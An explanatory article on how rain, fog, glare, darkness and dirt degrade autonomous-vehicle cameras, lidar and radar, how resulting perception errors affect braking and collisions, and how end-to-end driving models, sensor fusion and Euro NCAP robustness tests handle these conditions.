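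A single raindrop near a lidar can cause a false echo, just as dirt on its cover can. Usually the drop blocks only part of the beam, and the rest travels on and produces a second echo from a car behind the drop. Many lidars record several echoes per pulse, so their software can choose the last one. In dense fog there may be no later echo. Snowflakes are often larger than raindrops, reflect light well and fall slowly, so they also produce many false points. Snow on the ground hides lane markings and kerbs, and no improvement to the sensor would make them visible.

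Fog barely affects radar because radar waves, 3.9 mm long at 77 GHz, are several hundred times longer than a fog droplet is wide. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so heavy rain does affect radar.

The long waves also limit how much detail a radar can resolve. The smallest angle at which it can tell two objects apart is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For an antenna 10 cm wide, this is 0.039 radians, or about 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. The radar may therefore fail to distinguish a pedestrian from a parked car next to them. *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for driving in bad weather, describes radar as more robust than cameras and lidar but limited to coarse geometry.

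### Driving into a low sun

Each pixel of a camera collects electrons in proportion to the light that falls on it. If a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons and its electronics add about 5 electrons of noise, the brightest surface it can measure is about 2,000 times as bright as the darkest. This ratio is the camera's dynamic range. A road that reflects a low sun can easily be more than 2,000 times as bright as a pedestrian in the shadow of a lorry.

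A pixel is saturated when additional light no longer changes its value. If the road and the white line on it both saturate, they have the same value and the line disappears from the image. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) describes this as the indirect effect of sun glare and warns that the missing markings may lead a car to choose the wrong direction.

Sunlight affects the image directly when it shines into the camera. The lens and windscreen scatter some of this light across the image, and pitted glass scatters more. If a pixel that views the road collects 100 electrons and one that views a pedestrian's coat collects 20, the contrast between them is 80 per cent. Stray light that added 1,500 electrons to each would reduce the contrast to 5 per cent.

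Software can subtract the 1,500 electrons from stray light, but subtracting a constant doesn't remove the noise they add. Light arrives at random, and the resulting noise is about the square root of the number of electrons. Stray light therefore raises the noise from 10 electrons to 40, and the difference of 80 electrons falls from eight times the noise to only twice the noise.

Exposure control can recover detail in a bright road by shortening the exposure, but this makes the shadows noisier. Many car cameras combine a short and a long exposure to capture both the road and the shadows, which greatly extends the dynamic range, although objects may move between the two exposures. Combining exposures cannot separate light reflected by a pedestrian from stray light that fell on the same pixels.

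*How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tested software that reduces glare after the camera has taken the image. It reports improvements in several tasks, including object detection, distance estimation and lane detection. It also lists oncoming headlights and reflections from snow or ice as sources of glare, so glare can occur at times other than sunrise and sunset. Glare-reduction software can restore contrast where some signal is left, but any detail it adds to a fully saturated area is a guess.

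Glare can also be hard to recognise because its appearance varies between cameras and with shutter speed and exposure, according to *Robust Glare Detection* (2021). A maker that changes the camera may therefore have to retest its glare detection.

### Too little light

At night, a longer camera exposure reduces noise relative to the signal but increases motion blur. If a pixel collects 25 electrons in 5 milliseconds, the noise is about 5 electrons, or 20 per cent of the signal. A 20-millisecond exposure collects 100 electrons and halves the relative noise to 10 per cent.

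In low light, a camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs the image when the car turns. In a bend where the car turns by 20 degrees per second, it rotates by 0.4 degrees during a 20-millisecond exposure. If the camera has 1920 pixels across a 100-degree view, this smears the image by about 8 pixels. A pedestrian 50 metres away is only about 11 pixels wide, so much of the pedestrian's outline blurs into the background. Amplifying the signal electronically brightens the image but amplifies the noise from the light just as much. Better headlights or a larger lens would increase the light reaching the sensor each second, which exposure control cannot do.

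Radar and lidar send out their own waves, so darkness hardly affects them.

### Rain and fog in a test hall

In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues compared the three kinds of sensor in a hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. They produced rain at 16 and 98 mm/h, and fog with a visibility of about 8 metres. A white Audi Q2 drove towards the stationary sensors from 20 metres away at 15 to 20 km/h, with the hall lit or completely dark.

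The radar returned many points from the car in every condition, the most in dry air and the fewest in heavy rain. It also detected raindrops, up to about 5 metres away in light rain and 11 metres in heavy rain. The software grouped these echoes with those from stationary objects. This could also happen on a moving car, because falling drops have little forward speed.

The lidar lost much more. The number of ground points fell from about 14,000 in dry conditions to 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. In rain, puddles deflected some of the beams. In fog, droplets around the lidar sent back so much light that they formed a ring of false points, and fewer beams reached the ground.

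For the camera, Sezgin and colleagues used a YOLO detector they had trained on real road scenes. By day, fog reduced its confidence score for the car the most, and the score came close to its dry-air values only at short distances. At night the detector often missed the car, although nearly half of its training images were night scenes. The night test was hard because the approaching car had its lights on but nothing illuminated it from the sensors' side.

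Two simple measures of signal quality were misleading because they were highest in fog, the worst condition. The lidar's average echo was strongest in fog because the average included false points close to the sensor. The overall contrast of the camera image was highest in fog by day because the fog in this hall widened the range of brightness across the picture, even though fog lowers the contrast of distant objects.

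The ranking of the sensors is probably more reliable than the size of their losses. Few drivers ever meet fog with a visibility of 8 metres, in which, by the contrast law, a camera keeps 15 per cent of the contrast at 5 metres and a lidar 2 per cent of its echo. The rain rate in mm/h also describes rain incompletely, because the same amount of water blocks twice as much light in 1 mm drops as in 2 mm drops. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) addresses this kind of problem with a framework for judging how credible simulated rain is in perception tests.

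### Production cars after dark

About 77 per cent of the pedestrians killed in the United States in 2023 died at night, according to *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a track test by the American Automobile Association. The association's engineers drove four cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at walking speed. The asphalt was dry, the cars used dipped headlights, and there was no street lighting.

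In a similar test in 2019, earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy in every night run. The newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs: the Toyota Camry in all five of its runs, the Tesla Model 3 in four, the Honda Accord in two and the Chevrolet Malibu in one. Between the two tests, Fortune (2022) reported on a night test of 23 cars by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in which more than half of the cars failed to detect the dummy or slowed too late.

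Automatic braking at night has clearly improved, but the 60 per cent average describes none of the four cars well. The Honda's results show that darkness can delay detection as well as prevent it. By day the car began to brake about 11.5 metres before the dummy. At night it braked in three of five runs, starting 5.9, 8.9 and 9.9 metres before the dummy. In the 5.9-metre run it still hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h.

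### When two conditions meet

Suppose a detector needs a contrast of 10 per cent, and a pedestrian 50 metres ahead has a contrast of 80 per cent in clear air. Fog with a visibility of 100 metres reduces this to 18 per cent. Stray light that cuts the contrast to a quarter leaves 20 per cent. The detector still detects her in either condition alone, but together they leave 4.5 per cent and it misses her. Testing each condition separately would not reveal this failure.

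Some combinations of light and weather also create new optical problems, such as glare from wet roads. Dry asphalt scatters sunlight in many directions, while a film of water reflects it like a mirror, often straight towards the camera. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes a collection of glare images that includes wet roads where the sun's glare hides the markings. The survey also notes that little research deals specifically with strong light.

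AAA's test gives a striking example from production cars. The engineers repeated the runs with the dummy in high-visibility clothing of the type that road workers wear. The table gives the number of runs in which each car avoided the dummy:

| Condition | Honda Accord | Toyota Camry |
|---|---|---|
| Day, standard clothing | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Day, high-visibility clothing | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Night, standard clothing | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
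| Night, high-visibility clothing | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

For the Honda, the clothing alone caused no failures and darkness alone caused three, so adding the two effects would give three failures for the combination. Instead, all five runs failed, and the car neither warned nor braked in any of them. The reflective strips may have shone so brightly in the headlights that the camera recorded a pattern of bands and little of the person, though AAA did not test this explanation.

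In five night runs with each type of clothing, the Honda reacted three times to standard clothing and never to high-visibility clothing. If the clothing made no difference, all three reactions would still fall in the standard group by chance in about one in 12 such tests. The result justifies a larger test, particularly since AAA found that the effect of high-visibility clothing at night varied between cars, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

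### A stop sign in two thousand scenarios

Vassilev and colleagues designed their stop-sign simulation to test such combinations systematically. They set cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction to three levels each, and combined them with four degrees of occlusion:

3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios

A second set of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather, more obstacles and altered signs. Among the weather settings, fog density and sun height had the greatest influence. Denser fog lowered the confidence of one detector, YOLOv8, regardless of how much of the sign was hidden.

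To find out whether two conditions are worse together than the sum of their separate effects, one needs four results: neither condition, each one alone, and both. The case studies rarely provide all four. The closest comparison comes from three runs with the recoloured stop sign described earlier, again with a required mean confidence of 0.75 by 25.55 metres:

| Conditions with the altered sign | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Finally confident at |
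|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| "Severe sun glare" | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Dense fog and a low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The glare run by Vassilev and colleagues is weak evidence about glare, because the simulated sun stood 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun cannot shine into a camera. They describe the same setting as night in other runs. They treat the run as evidence that glare and the altered sign compound each other, but confidence at the critical distance was no lower than on a clear day.

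Fog with a low sun had a much clearer effect, almost eliminating the detectors' remaining confidence at 25.55 metres. Oddly, their confidence then rose earlier than on the clear day. The fog may have muted the sign's false colours, or single runs may vary this much. Without a test of a normal sign in the same fog, it is impossible to tell whether the combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses.

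The type of obstacle can matter more than the severity of the weather. In one run with full cloud, maximum rain, 57 per cent fog density and a tree partly blocking the sign, mean confidence was still 0.70 at the stopping distance. It then rose briefly above 0.75, fell again, and settled at a high level only at about 8 metres. In clear weather, the parked ambulance described earlier reduced confidence at the stopping distance to almost zero.

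### What simulated weather leaves out

The NIST study used the driving simulator CARLA, whose images are not photorealistic and whose weather is greatly simplified. Its cameras also produce fairly sharp images at high speed, without the motion blur that makes real night driving difficult. The drives with a real car tested a sign partly hidden by a person, but no bad weather. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also found that testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten levels per weather setting would increase the number of scenarios from 972 to 400,000.

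According to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), CARLA's simulated bad weather mainly affects the camera, while lidar and radar remain idealised. This is another weakness for studies that combine several sensors. The paper adds its own models of rain and fog but leaves the radar data unchanged, because it treats the effect of weather on radar as negligible and has no validated model of it.

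Leaving radar undisturbed in a benchmark is defensible for fog. For heavy rain, it probably overstates radar's performance, since radar registered false echoes up to 11 metres away in Ingolstadt and a film of water on its cover can remove much of its range. If a benchmark degrades only the other sensors, some of the advantage of adding radar comes from that assumption.

*Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* adds artificial fog to photographs of real roads. The roads and cars look realistic, but the fog may not. In the comparison by Agnihotri and colleagues, networks' performance in artificial fog was a poor predictor of their performance in real fog. *ObsDriveBench* criticises most bad-weather research for stopping at detection and segmentation and rarely examining how a system makes decisions when its sensors give conflicting readings.

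### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which awards safety stars to new cars, began scoring some of these conditions in January 2026. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that it did so because cars that did well in narrowly defined track tests could do much worse after small, realistic changes.

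The new "robustness layers" add such changes to the standard tests. Some vary the speed or path of the other road user. Others concern perception and include darkness, glare, bad weather and clutter such as street furniture. For frontal collisions and lane departures, about 80 per cent of the score comes from the standard range of tests, 10 per cent from more demanding speeds and impact positions, and the remaining 10 per cent from all the robustness layers together.

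The evidence that Euro NCAP requires differs between conditions:

| Condition | What the maker must demonstrate | Track check by Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, fog, dirt, ice | Function stays available | No |
| Low sun | Function stays available | No |
| Darkness (1 lux) | Performance | Possible on request |
| Headlamp glare | Performance | Possible on request |
| Clutter | Performance | Possible on request |

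Carmakers support their claims about perception with their own data from real roads. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) includes track checks for clutter, obstructed views and glare, but none for rain or fog.

Euro NCAP requires a function to keep working in bad weather but accepts some loss of performance. This is a weak requirement, because a car could meet it even if it detects pedestrians much later in fog. A car that switches off emergency braking and warns the driver when its camera can barely detect anything could get a worse rating than one that leaves the braking on. However, testers cannot schedule low sun or natural fog for a particular day, so data from public roads may be the only practical evidence for now.

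In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how the layers that can be tested on a track affect the sensors themselves. They fitted a saloon with one current automotive camera and one long-range radar, and drove it towards other vehicles whose position they knew to within 2 cm. For each distance band, they calculated the detection rate, the share of sensor readings in which the target appeared.

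Darkness had by far the largest effect. At night, the camera detected the target clearly less often, and its estimates of distance and speed ahead got worse. Darkness hardly affected the radar. Clutter made no significant difference to the camera and only slightly changed the radar's distance error in one scenario. Turning the target at an angle had a larger effect, lowering the camera's detection rate between 100 and 150 metres. In most tests with a car crossing from the side, neither sensor detected it early enough to judge any layer, because both had too narrow a field of view.

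Perez and colleagues' result for clutter seems to contradict research by Palao and colleagues on four complete cars. In some of those cars, a few traffic cones, a parked vehicle or a partly hidden pedestrian greatly reduced the braking response. But Perez and colleagues used vehicles as targets, which are larger and easier to detect than pedestrians. They also measured only the sensors' object lists, which don't show whether a system that detects a pedestrian among cones also identifies the danger to her in time.

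Perez and colleagues conclude that makers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting the control logic, without paying for better sensors in every car. Their data support this for small changes in a target's speed or path, but the study did not test rain, fog or sun glare. For darkness, the conclusion depends on the radar, because even adjusted braking logic can't respond to a pedestrian whom neither sensor has detected.

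## From perception errors to steering and braking

A perception error becomes dangerous when it changes what the car does and leaves too little distance to correct it. Many errors don't affect steering or braking. For example, the car will usually drive the same way if the detector misses a parked car on the far side of the road or loses a pedestrian for a tenth of a second.

The room for error depends on the braking distance:

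braking distance = v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second and a is the deceleration. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs 12 metres to stop if it decelerates at 8 m/s². If its software and brakes take half a second to respond, it covers another 7 metres first. With a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the car has to react by the time it is 19 metres away from her, which leaves 21 metres, or 1.5 seconds, to spare.

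### Missed, late, misplaced and invented objects

If the detector misses the pedestrian for one second, the car still stops in time. If it misses her for two seconds, the car is only 12 metres away when it starts to react, and it hits her at about 37 km/h.

If a car starts braking D metres after its spare distance has run out, it reaches the pedestrian at a speed of √(2aD), where a is its deceleration. Braking one metre too late leads to an impact at 14 km/h, and braking four metres too late doubles that speed. An error of a metre or two can therefore be irrelevant at long range but serious at short range.

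Errors in an object's position follow the same pattern. The slightly tilted camera described earlier places a pedestrian at 61 metres when the true distance is 50, which does little harm because the car would not brake yet. The error shrinks as the car approaches, but a system that waits until the last moment would still brake about 1.3 metres too late and hit the pedestrian at 16 km/h. A sideways error matters most near the edge of the lane, where half a metre separates a pedestrian in the car's path from one on the pavement.

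A phantom object can make the car brake or swerve for no reason. Half a second of hard braking takes about 14 km/h off the car's speed. This is unpleasant on an empty road and can cause a collision if another car is close behind. A phantom beside the road may have no effect.

### Tracking hides short gaps

Most systems have a tracker between the detector and the planner, software that links detections of the same object across successive images. The tracker predicts where each known object should be in the next image, looks for a detection nearby, and uses it to correct the object's estimated position and speed. If it finds no detection, it keeps the object at its predicted position for a while.

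Suppose a tracker receives 20 images per second and reports a new object after three detections in a row. Its detector finds a pedestrian in 90 per cent of images through a clean windscreen and in 50 per cent through a dirty one, with misses occurring at random. On average, the tracker then needs 3.7 images to report the pedestrian through the clean windscreen and 14 through the dirty one. The dirty windscreen therefore delays the report by about half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres.

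Once the tracker has reported the pedestrian, however, the dirty windscreen hardly matters if misses are independent. A detector that misses her half the time has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing her in all of the next ten images, so the tracker can keep reporting her steadily to the planner. In practice, dirt often causes long runs of misses, which lengthen the wait before the tracker first reports her and increase the risk of losing her afterwards.

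The prediction can also be wrong. If the pedestrian was walking towards the road at 1.4 m/s and stops at the kerb just as a half-second gap begins, the tracker places her 0.7 metres into the road by the end of the gap. The tracker also retains phantoms. If the detector mistakes a patch of spray for an object in three images, the patch stays on the list for half a second after the last false detection. Deleting objects sooner would remove phantoms faster but would also drop real pedestrians during short gaps.

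### Eighteen thousand crossings of one junction

Researchers can measure how such errors affect collisions by bypassing the sensors and altering the object list directly. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,356 simulated runs, 9,661 of them with injected errors, which the paper calls hallucinations. In each run, an automated car approached a junction without traffic lights, where five vehicles with right of way crossed from the left at up to 54 km/h. The controller looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to reach it.

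The odds of a collision are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one. Without injected errors they were about 0.01, and with them they were about three times as high. The table gives the odds for each type of error relative to the runs without any:

| Injected error | Collision odds, relative |
|---|---|
| A vehicle missing from the list | 5.2 |
| A blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.9 |
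| All objects rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 |
| A phantom vehicle | 2.2 |
| Data delayed by 0.3 or 0.6 seconds | 1.8 |
| Wrong distances to the junction | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

Missing objects were the most dangerous error on average, but effects varied widely. A delay of 0.3 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, while a delay of 0.6 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating the objects 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. When the missing or phantom vehicle was the third in the line, the odds fell to a quarter of the normal value. The same error can evidently be harmful or harmless depending on where the traffic is.

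Errors that lasted for the whole run multiplied the odds by 3.9, and errors that came and went multiplied them by 2.3. The first figure probably understates the danger of lasting errors. The simulation gave each run in that group a chance of between 1 and 50 per cent of having an error, so fewer than one in five of those runs contained one.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that the smallest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.6 to 7.0 metres on average. This result is doubtful because the distance fell by 1.6 metres even at the 1 per cent setting, where almost none of the runs meant to have lasting errors had any. Something else may have differed between the runs with and without the injection software. The collision figures are more convincing because the odds of a collision did not rise at 1 or 5 per cent, then climbed steadily to 8.5 times the normal value at 50 per cent.

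The study covers one junction and a deliberately simple controller, so its ranking may not apply elsewhere. No vehicle followed the automated car, which makes phantoms look less dangerous than they would be on a busy road. The smallest rotation tested, 5 degrees, had no significant effect on collisions, and even that is far larger than the fraction of a degree that a sagging bracket might cause.

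### Worn tyres on a wet road

The braking distance of 12 metres assumes that the tyres can deliver 8 m/s². Worn tyres on a wet road might manage only 5 m/s², and the braking distance from 50 km/h grows to 19 metres, or 26 metres with the half-second delay. Now suppose that rain and a hazy windscreen also reduce the distance at which the camera detects the pedestrian from 40 to 22 metres. If the car brakes as soon as it detects her, the four combinations are:

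| Tyres and road | Detected at | Distance needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, dry | 40 m | 19 m | Stops with 21 m to spare |
| Good, dry | 22 m | 19 m | Stops with 3 m to spare |
| Worn, wet | 40 m | 26 m | Stops with 14 m to spare |
| Worn, wet | 22 m | 26 m | Hits her at 23 km/h |

If the camera and the tyres had been tested separately, the car would have stopped before hitting the pedestrian in both tests. On the road, poor visibility and a slippery surface often occur together because rain causes both.

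A wrong assumption about the tyres can do more damage than the poor view. Emergency braking systems tend to brake late, to avoid false alarms. A planner that assumes 8 m/s² and brakes at the last possible moment waits until the pedestrian is 19 metres away, however early the camera detected her. With a real deceleration of 5 m/s², the impact speed is:

initial speed × √(1 − real deceleration ÷ assumed deceleration)

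From 50 km/h this gives 31 km/h, which is worse than the last row of the table.

Extra load changes a car's maximum deceleration little as long as the brakes are strong enough, because the added weight also presses the tyres harder onto the road. In gentler braking, though, the same brake force slows a heavier car less. If 400 kg of passengers and luggage are added to a 1,500 kg car, a brake pressure that used to give 4 m/s² gives 3.2 m/s², and stopping from 50 km/h takes 31 metres instead of 24. A controller that measures the deceleration can raise the pressure to compensate, but worn or overheated brakes may not be able to supply much more force. The load can also tilt the camera and shift the distances estimated from its images.

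Wear in the steering makes the car deviate slightly from its planned path. If the front wheels of a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase point 0.2 degrees to one side, the car drifts by about 1 metre over 40 metres of road. Normally the car detects the drift from the lane markings within a second and corrects it after moving less than 15 cm sideways. This correction depends on the camera, so steering wear that is harmless when the markings are clearly visible becomes a problem when glare or snow hides them.

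Learned planners do not usually receive tyre grip, load or brake condition as input. The inputs listed for the models in the tests below are camera images, the car's recent movement and, in one case, lidar and radar data. A network could in principle infer some of the missing information from the recent movement. But gentle braking at 2 m/s² looks the same whether the road allows 5 or 8 m/s², so the movement does not reveal the limit until the car needs it. Conventional stability control can detect slipping wheels, but it has the same difficulty before they begin to slip.

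### From images straight to a path

The chain described so far is modular, with separate software for detection, tracking and planning, so an engineer can read the object list and see that the pedestrian is missing. An end-to-end system is trained as a whole to turn camera images into a planned path, which is a series of points that a conventional controller follows using the steering, accelerator and brakes.

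Some newer end-to-end systems use vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and can describe a scene or give a reason for a manoeuvre. If such a model also outputs a path, developers call it a vision-language-action model. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that these systems avoid the errors that build up between separate modules, but provide no object boxes or confidence scores for tracing a wrong decision to its cause.

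An end-to-end network can plan a sensible path around a pedestrian whom a separate detector would have scored just below its threshold. But when the planned path does not account for her, the path alone does not show whether the network failed to detect her, estimated her distance wrongly or predicted that she would wait.

Liao and colleagues tested several such systems on 5,689 recorded moments from the driving dataset nuScenes, with artificially corrupted images. They measured how far the planned path was from the path the human driver took over three seconds, and how often it would have led to a collision. UniAD and VAD plan without a language model. DriveVLM, which the researchers rebuilt from its published description, and their own RoboDriveVLM use one. All four versions in this table use only cameras:

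| Images | UniAD | VAD | DriveVLM | RoboDriveVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.66 m, 0.13% | 0.72 m, 0.22% | 0.69 m, 0.29% | 0.43 m, 0.18% |
| Dark | 0.84 m, 0.35% | 0.77 m, 0.45% | 0.85 m, 0.50% | 0.65 m, 0.31% |
| Fog | 0.81 m, 0.56% | 0.75 m, 0.30% | 0.81 m, 0.44% | 0.62 m, 0.29% |
| Snow | 1.05 m, 0.69% | 1.11 m, 0.89% | 0.86 m, 0.49% | 0.49 m, 0.21% |
| Motion blur | 1.18 m, 1.18% | 0.96 m, 0.62% | 0.77 m, 0.38% | 0.53 m, 0.22% |

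Every system got worse in every condition, and collision rates often rose much more than path errors. In fog, UniAD's path error rose by less than a quarter while its collision rate quadrupled. A half-metre shift that would be harmless on an empty road can cause a collision next to a parked lorry.

Liao and colleagues conclude that models with language are more robust to corrupted images. The table supports this for snow and motion blur, where path errors and collision rates rose by a smaller proportion in DriveVLM and RoboDriveVLM than in UniAD and VAD. But in fog, VAD had the smallest relative increases of the four. In the dark, RoboDriveVLM's path error rose by half, compared with only 7 per cent for VAD. DriveVLM's collision rate was more than twice UniAD's with uncorrupted images, and it remained higher than UniAD's in the dark. Small differences in collision rate mean little, because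 a rate of 0.13 per cent corresponds to about seven of the 5,689 moments.

### A steady average over unsteady paths

A larger model gave a more reassuring average. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model with 10 billion parameters, on 1,996 recorded driving scenes. Both researchers work at NVIDIA. The model plans 6.4 seconds ahead as 64 points and writes a short explanation, such as that it is slowing down because the car ahead is braking. They gave it clean images and eight altered versions of each scene:

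| Images | Mean path error | Explanation changed | Path clearly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Mildest noise | 2.01 m | 18% | 19% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 17% | 18% |
| Brightness cut to 40% | 2.06 m | 39% | 52% |
| Dense fog | 2.09 m | 34% | 47% |
| Strongest noise | 2.30 m | 53% | 71% |

Dense fog increased the mean error by less than 5 per cent, even though nearly half of the paths clearly changed. Paths can change without increasing the mean error. For example, if a planned path moves from 1 metre left of the human driver's path to 1 metre right of it, the error is the same, but the car may now cross the lane marking.

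"Clearly changed" means that the two paths differed by more than 5 metres. The study's formula combines the differences at all 64 points, so 5 metres corresponds to roughly 0.6 metres at each point. When the explanation changed too, the average difference was 21.8 metres, or about 2.7 metres per point, compared with 0.5 metres per point when the explanation stayed the same. The researchers counted an explanation as changed if any word differed. The model chooses its words partly at random, and although the researchers fixed the random numbers, a tiny change in the image can still change the wording. Testing clean images with different random numbers would show how much the paths vary without fog.

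Rare, serious errors are also hard to see in an average over ordinary scenes. Braking half a second late for a pedestrian leaves the car up to 7 metres from where it should be. If this happened in one scene in a hundred, and nothing changed in the others, the mean error would rise by at most 0.07 metres, slightly less than the effect of dense fog. The average may also stay steady because the model has access to the car's recent movement, and in many scenes the best plan is to carry on as before.

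Noise caused a gradual decline. Priyadershi and Frtunikj fit a straight line to four noise levels and calculate an extra 0.05 metres of error for every 10 units of noise. They admit that four points are few. The error also rose more than twice as much between the two strongest levels as between the two mildest, so the line could underestimate the error at noise levels above those tested. None of six standard methods for cleaning up the images before they reached the model brought a statistically significant improvement.

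### What happens after the first wrong move

These tests replay recorded drives, so the next image always comes from where the human driver went. On the road, a car that drifts 20 cm to the left receives its next image from 20 cm further left, and may correct the error or make it worse. *MomADv2* (2026) describes this as the advantage of closed-loop tests, in which each action affects the vehicle's later position and sensor data.

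Of two widely used driving tests, NAVSIM is non-reactive, while Bench2Drive runs 220 simulated routes and renders new sensor data after each planning step, according to *Driving on Memory* (2026). NAVSIM takes a weighted average of progress, comfort and time to collision, then multiplies it by penalties for collisions the car caused and for leaving the drivable area. A serious error can therefore reduce the score for a scene to zero, even if the car drove smoothly.

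The evidence from corrupted recordings supports the claim that planned paths get worse as image quality falls, slightly on average and a lot in some scenes, but it doesn't establish how far a closed-loop driving score would fall. In closed-loop driving, a brief error might have little effect because the next image corrects it, while a small lasting error, which a recording keeps resetting, might do more harm. Most of these tests also use weather, darkness and noise, though *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a partly covered lens to glare, fog and motion blur. It tests models on answering questions about driving scenes, including whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

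### How a second sensor compensates

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one description of the surroundings. The rule for combining detections strongly affects how many objects the car misses. Suppose that in fog a camera misses 20 per cent of pedestrians and a radar misses 30 per cent, independently of each other. If the car accepts an object that either sensor detects, it misses 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.3). If it requires both sensors to detect the object, it misses 44 per cent, which is worse than either sensor alone. However, requiring both removes most false detections.

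A common way to combine position measurements is to weight each sensor by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. If a camera locates a pedestrian 50 metres away to within 0.1 metres sideways, and a radar to within 0.5 metres, the weights are 100 and 4, so the camera contributes 96 per cent of the result. This works very well until a knock turns the camera by one degree. The camera's measurement is then wrong by 0.9 metres, and the fused position is wrong by almost as much, because the software still uses 0.1 metres as the camera's typical error. With a realistic value of 1 metre, the camera's share would drop to 20 per cent and the fused error to less than 0.2 metres.

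A learned fusion network has no such list of weights. It learns from its training data how much to rely on each sensor, and if the cameras were always clean in training, it may rely on them too much. The results for RoboDriveVLM contain a good example. Liao and colleagues also built a version that receives lidar and radar data, which they compared with the camera-only version:

| Condition | Path error, cameras only | Path error, cameras, lidar and radar |
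|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.43 m | 0.39 m |
| Dark | 0.65 m | 0.57 m |
| Too bright | 0.56 m | 0.41 m |
| Fog | 0.62 m | 0.41 m |
| Snow | 0.49 m | 0.42 m |
| Rain | 0.52 m | 0.41 m |
| Motion blur | 0.53 m | 0.40 m |

The additional sensors helped in every condition, and mostly much more than on clean data. Darkness was the exception, even though it was the only condition in which the researchers left the lidar data unchanged. The fused model's path error still rose by almost half, apparently because the model continued to rely on the dark camera images.

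The researchers reduced the error in the dark to 0.50 metres by adapting the model to 32 samples of the new conditions. Their method compares the paths planned from the cameras, from the lidar and from all sensors together, and trains the model towards the path it rates most probable. This is risky if the wrong sensor produces the most confident result. The dirty lidar described earlier, for example, produced detections of nonexistent objects with scores of up to 0.9.

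### Snow on the camera and the radar

Multiplying the miss rates of two sensors is only correct if their errors are independent. In darkness they are fairly close to independent, because darkness hampers a camera but leaves radar and lidar almost unaffected. But mud and wet snow can cover both sensors at once, and this common-cause failure removes much of the benefit of having a second sensor.

Suppose dirt or snow blocks the camera and the radar for 1 per cent of a winter's driving time each. If the blockages are independent, both sensors are blocked together for 0.01 per cent of the time. If half of the blockages come from slush that covers both at once, they are blocked together for about 0.5 per cent of the time. A safety calculation that assumes independence would then underestimate this time by a factor of about 50, even if it used the correct failure rate for each sensor.

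The position of the sensors can matter as much as their type. A wiper clears the glass in front of a windscreen camera, while a radar low in the bumper collects slush from the car ahead, so the two are less likely to fail together than two sensors side by side on the bumper. Giving each sensor its own washer and heater also makes it less likely that both fail at once.

### Cameras alone or several types of sensor

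Waymo's driverless taxis use cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras. In a talk in summer 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov argued that cameras alone are not enough for a car without a driver. He accepts that cameras can "approximately match" a human driver (TechRadar, *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*), but says that safety then stops improving "way too early", before it reaches the level he considers necessary (CleanTechnica, *Waymo CEO*, 2026).

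His colleague Srikanth Thirumalai made the same point about sensors in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". He said Waymo had found visibility far better with all three types of sensor than with one or more removed. Waymo (2026) also argues that safe AI "requires equally resilient inputs".

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has long taken the opposite view, and in 2019 he called lidars "expensive sensors that are unnecessary" (Fortune, 2025). More recently, in opposing a New Jersey bill for a three-year trial of driverless vehicles, Tesla has argued that the law should judge results and leave the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. According to Tesla North's *Tesla is Calling on Fans to Fight a New Jersey Bill* (2026), the company wants the trial to be technology-neutral and open to any qualified business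 on the basis of safety performance. Asianet Newsable quotes Tesla's complaint: "Rather than prioritizing real safety outcomes and performance, the bill specifically bans Tesla". On its campaign page, *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, Tesla also says the bill would deny residents a more affordable way to travel.

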